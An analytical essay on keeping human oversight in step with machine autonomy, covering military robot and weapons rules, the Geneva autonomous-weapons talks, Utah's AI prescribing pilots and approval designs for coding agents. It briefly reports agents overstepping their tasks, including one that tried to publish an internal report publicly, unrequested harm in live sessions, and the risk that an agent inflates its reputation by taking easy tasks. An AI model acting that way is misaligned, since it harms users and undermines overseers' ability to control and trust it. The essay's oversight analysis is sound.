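One step towards autonomy does not reliably lead to the next, and some programmes stall after years of work, as the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle did. Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes the Army's 2019 plan for three armed versions, from a light one of up to 10 tons to a heavy one of 20 to 30. The robots would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. Operators in the crewed vehicles would control the robots at first, and the Army hoped that one person might eventually control several.

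The Army repeatedly narrowed its plan. In 2020 it ordered four light and four medium prototypes. By 2023 it was concentrating on the light version, and in 2024 it settled on a single vehicle with a common chassis. After a test of off-road driving software that June, one official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think".

In March 2025, companies heard that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition. Two months later the Army stopped the programme. Army sources told Breaking Defense that leaders had chosen the programme for budget cuts and didn't want to depend on one supplier at almost $3 million per vehicle. The Army stopped it despite years of development and a chosen winner, which counts against a strong form of path dependence.

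It is much weaker evidence that the Army had turned against delegation, because none of the reported reasons concerned oversight or the ethics of armed robots. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the Army was moving in a different and cheaper direction. That August the Army asked companies for ground robots costing less than $650,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025). Soldiers had to be able to drive the robots by remote control, but the robots also needed software to follow a route, follow a leader and stand guard.

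Demand for robots continued after the programme ended, as the common-cause explanation would predict. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* announced demonstrations of commercial self-driving software on military vehicles for May 2026. *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles in June, worth nearly $20 million.

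Other reversals are clearer. The Air Force put pilots back into nuclear clouds in 1948, and Uber put a second person back in its test cars, though only after a fatal crash in Tempe. In both cases, someone reconsidered the whole arrangement.

### Independence that users don't grant

According to Anthropic's early 2026 study, people who use coding agents also give them less independence than the models can handle, which Anthropic called a "deployment overhang". The evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but uninterrupted runs in Claude Code very rarely lasted even one hour.

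The comparison is loose, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may finish the same task much faster. METR also tested models where mistakes had no consequences. A 50 percent success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised with a customer database, so part of the overhang may reflect people's good judgement about how much autonomy to allow.

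The people who let the agent do more at a time are often those best able to direct it. In a later study, Anthropic used a model to rate how well users understood their tasks. Each request from an expert set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice. The gap persisted within each kind of work. Delegating more in this way looks more like a considered choice than a gradual loss of care, although experts may also write requests that call for more work.

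These findings count against the idea that people hand over every task as soon as a machine can do it. They don't rule out a slower creep, in which a machine's independence lags behind its capability for years but still grows without anyone deciding how far it should go.

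## Which limits and stages keep oversight in step?

If a machine can gain independence for years without anyone deciding how much it should have, some rule has to force that decision. One option is a limit set in advance, such as a ban on robots that kill. Another is a stage gate, which lets a machine take on a new task or work with fewer approvals only after it has met a stated condition. Limits are easy to state, but the people who set them can often waive or rewrite them. Gates adapt better as machines improve, if the evidence used to approve each step comes from the task the machine would be allowed to do next.

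### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the American military's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets. It replaced *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and kept that version's central requirement. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

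A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. It needs approval again before it reaches troops, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or it must stop or get input from the operator.

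An approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. The *Vincennes* disaster shows why surroundings belong on that list, since engineers had designed Aegis for the North Atlantic and the ship was in the Persian Gulf. But a defensive system like Aegis might never have needed the review in the first place, because the directive exempts several kinds of weapon:

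| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected | A drone that follows the truck its pilot clicked on |
| Supervised weapons that defend crewed vessels, vehicles or bases from sudden or massed attacks, and select only objects as targets | Phalanx |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and select only objects as targets | A gun protecting a robot boat from drones |
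| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects | A jammer that picks which drones to disrupt |

Unarmed vehicles, mines and cyber operations fall outside the directive. A robot could haul supplies for years without being covered, then be fitted with a remote-controlled gun without a senior review, because a person would still pick the targets. The review would begin only when the robot started choosing targets itself. This reserves senior officials' time for the largest change in independence, but the potential for harm rises earlier, when the robot is armed. The list of changes that require a new review also omits changes in the number of weapons each operator supervises.

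The exemption for defence is less safe than it sounds. The Patriot missile system would probably qualify for the exemption when protecting a base from missiles, yet it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

It is hard to tell whether the reviews have stopped any weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019, seven years after the first version, that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant for "urgent military need". The reviews may still have deterred engineers from proposing certain weapons. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not explain how it was carrying out the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

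Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. That makes waivers harder to hide from Congress, but the weapon may already be in use when the report arrives.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) also criticizes the central requirement, arguing that neither version of the directive made clear what an "appropriate" level of judgement is. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

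The directive's 2023 rules may already be out of date, as it is unclear in late 2026 whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline for the update as early September. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement.

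Other decisions that year favoured speed. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027. The officials who conduct the reviews will be under pressure to approve weapons quickly, though none of this shows that the reviews will become weaker.

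### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty could set limits that no government can change on its own. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

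The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", though the instrument was no longer certain to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and because the talks were closed, parts of the account rely on what delegates passed on.

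The members agreed that a group of government experts would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war assume human decisions. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is an ethical problem that better technology cannot fix, and that a commander, unlike a machine, can be held accountable for violating the law. Supporters also want rules before the weapons become too common to control. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate.

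Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and had earlier insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary guidelines and proposed discussing them for five years. Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, defended the compromise as real progress, given the consensus rule. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

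The opponents are partly right about existing law, which already forbade whoever sent a drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia to attack civilians, whether or not software chose the final target. But that prohibition applies to individual attacks, and investigators had to take wreckage apart to learn how the drone worked. A treaty could require a minimum of human control in every attack.

Such a treaty would be hard to enforce, because a piloted drone and one that picks its own targets can share an airframe and differ only in a small computer and its software. The wording matters too. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A ban limited to those weapons might not have covered the software in Zaporizhzhia, which appears to have aimed at propane tanks.

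Løvold argues that countries serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Countries did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and most of the world joined the resulting ban, though Russia and the United States did not. In 2025, several of Russia's neighbours announced they were leaving the ban because they feared an invasion. A treaty can make a limit harder to abandon, but members can still leave if they feel threatened enough.

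### San Francisco's two votes

The Pentagon's directive does not cover police robots. In Dallas in 2016, officers had half an hour to come up with the idea of arming one. San Francisco had to consider the question in advance because a 2021 California law requires police forces to get their local elected body's approval for how they use military-style equipment.

The city's police asked for permission to use robots for deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work as well. They had no armed robots and said they did not plan to fit robots with guns, but they wanted the option of sending one in with an explosive charge. On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, on condition that only a few senior officers could authorise such an attack. After a week of protest and national news coverage, the board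 reversed itself on 6 December, banning the lethal use of robots for the time being and sending the question back to a committee.

Supporters had in mind a mass shooting in which officers could not reach the gunman without being killed. Opponents feared that killing at a distance would become too easy and that police would start using it outside such emergencies. Neither side had much evidence, since Dallas was the only U.S. case. The dispute was about the stakes of the task rather than the robot's autonomy, because an officer would have steered the robot and set off the charge.

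The reversal was possible because city laws need two votes. The second is usually a formality, but the wait for it gave the public a week to object. Reversing course was also easy because the police had not yet bought weapons or trained anyone to use them. The same vote would have been harder after five years of successful use, even with the same arguments.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah chose stages for AI that prescribes medicine. The state first let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. In October 2026 it started a pilot in which an AI from another company, Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions for acne, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. A doctor's role shrinks as the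 number of patients grows:

| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a sample every week |

A renewal repeats a decision a doctor has already made, while a new prescription requires a diagnosis, so success with renewals is weak evidence about new prescriptions. The acne pilot is therefore right to start its own count from zero. The harder task can still have lower stakes, since wrongly renewing a heart drug could do much more harm than choosing the wrong acne cream.

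If the doctor checks 100 cases and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. After 500 cases without an error, that limit falls to 0.6 percent, so 10,000 patients could still receive up to 60 wrong prescriptions. This may be acceptable if the errors cause a few weeks of irritated skin, but not if they cause permanent harm.

Rare harms could easily escape the pilot. If one prescription in 1,000 causes serious harm, the chance that none of the first 500 does so is

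0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61 percent.

To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the pilot would need about 3,000 clean cases.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor notices every error. If the doctor catches only half of them and finds none in 500 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. A bad skin reaction may appear only weeks later, so someone also has to follow up with patients after the prescription is checked.

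After the 500th patient, the main question is how quickly the doctor would notice a change. Suppose the AI issues 100 prescriptions a week and the doctor checks ten. A software update then raises the error rate to 2 percent, or two errors a week. The chance that a week's sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

so on average it would take five or six weeks, and about 11 wrong prescriptions, for the doctor to find the first. An update should therefore send the AI back to an earlier stage, at least briefly, just as a substantial change of algorithm requires a fresh review under Directive 3000.09.

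The decision to move to the next stage should depend on the errors found as well as the number of patients seen. One error in the first 100 patients would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 3 to about 4.7 percent, and whoever runs the pilot should decide beforehand whether that is low enough to continue. If the pilot moved on after 100 patients regardless of what the doctor had found, the first stage would protect only those 100 patients.

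### Plans, friction and automated checks

A coding agent can ask for 100 approvals in a day, so a programmer would finish Utah's first stage within a day, probably without reading most of the prompts. Designers of software agents have therefore looked for ways to focus people's attention on fewer decisions.

One way to keep oversight in step is to ask people to approve plans instead of single actions. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. Reading five plans a day for two minutes each takes ten minutes, while answering 100 prompts at ten seconds each takes about 17. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do, and the Anthropic agent that tried to publish an internal report on a public site was improvising. Plan approval therefore also needs a rule that the agent must ask again when it departs from the plan in a way that matters.

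Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter controls on agents as the stakes rise. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent would hold standing permissions. For high-stakes work, such as healthcare, it would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that passes part of its work to another agent could hand over only the permissions needed for that part. If an agent's record suddenly worsened or it behaved suspiciously, the system would cancel its access automatically.

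They also want agents to have "cognitive friction", which means questioning requests that break no rule but look wrong in context. An agent like the one in Philadelphia might then have stopped to ask whether a test should include a tip about a real murder. Such an agent is hard to build because it has to recognise the unusual case without interrupting people over every ordinary one.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents with a good reputation more freedom, but they recognise that an agent could build up its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose an agent has sent 10,000 reminders without error but has failed at 20 of 100 database repairs. Its success rate is 99.8 percent overall but 80 percent for repairs. They suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for each kind of work. That would help if someone defines the kinds narrowly enough, since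 "database work" might still combine harmless queries with repairs that can destroy data.

The proposed design comes with no experiments showing that it works. It also depends on rating the stakes correctly before the agent acts. Because close supervision costs money, it may be cheaper to give some high-stakes tasks to a person, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

A third design is an automated checker, which can include fixed limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has added "hard denies", actions that the checker should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Organisations can add their own. A user who still wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking "yes". At Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that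 the checker is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those actions were dangerous.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

The best test of these designs is whether they reduce harm in use. The closest available test is Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each one from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was graded 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. Manual sessions also did worse at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

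Users chose their own mode, and that choice could account for the whole gap. Suppose that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 10 percent of flagged sessions on live systems and 1 percent of other flagged sessions. The rate of serious harm would be 6.3 percent in flagged manual sessions if 59 percent of them involved live systems, and 2.4 percent in flagged auto mode sessions if 16 percent did. Such a large difference in the share of live-system sessions may be unlikely, but Anthropic encourages a difference in this direction by advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

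Looking only at flagged sessions can also distort the comparison between modes. For example, the safety system might flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the auto mode sessions ran longer. At Anthropic's rates, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then look much safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. If the system flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than it appears. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to tell which is the case.

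The comparison and the experiment on 1,053 testers together make it quite likely that auto mode is safer than clicking through prompts. They are weaker evidence that it is safer than a careful person working on a live system, where the choice matters most. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning the mode for similar work and counting harm in all sessions.

### What a stage gate needs

The decision to open a gate should rest on evidence from the next task, which is hard to get because the machine isn't yet allowed to do that task. One solution is to let the machine propose while a person decides, as in Utah's first stage. Another is to let it act where mistakes can't hurt anyone, such as on a copy of a database. Factories do something similar when they measure how hard a robot presses in the actual installation before anyone works beside it. Each method differs from real use in some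 way, since a database copy has no customers and a military exercise has no real enemy, so the first real cases still need close supervision.

The evidence should also cover how well the supervisor catches errors. Utah could mix 30 deliberately wrong prescriptions into those that a doctor reviews, then remove them before they reach a patient. If the doctor caught all 30, the rule of three would put the doctor's miss rate at no more than about 10 percent. If the doctor caught only 15, the doctor might be missing about half of the system's errors too, so a clean record would be much weaker evidence that the system prescribes correctly.

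A named person also has to decide on each change before it happens, which is what separates a planned expansion from creeping autonomy. Directive 3000.09, as written, does this well because it identifies the officials who must agree and requires them to review the weapon twice. But naming decision-makers does little good if they can't refuse or if nobody can find out what they decided. The Army leaders who kept the SWORDS robot behind sandbags, for example, had the authority to do so even after it had passed its safety certification.

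The decision-maker should consider the whole arrangement at each gate, including how many machines each person supervises. Comparing it only with the previous stage would allow standards to drift, as they did at NASA with the shuttle's O-rings.

Finally, there has to be a way to return to closer human control, with a trigger agreed in advance, such as a certain number of errors, a software update or a move to new surroundings. Going back can be hard. Claude Code returns to manual approval when the checker keeps blocking an agent, but by then the user may be out of the habit of reading prompts. A hospital that withdraws its AI needs doctors who can still find growths without it. Keeping those skills means paying people to practise work that the machine normally does, and the expense becomes harder to justify the longer the machine performs well.
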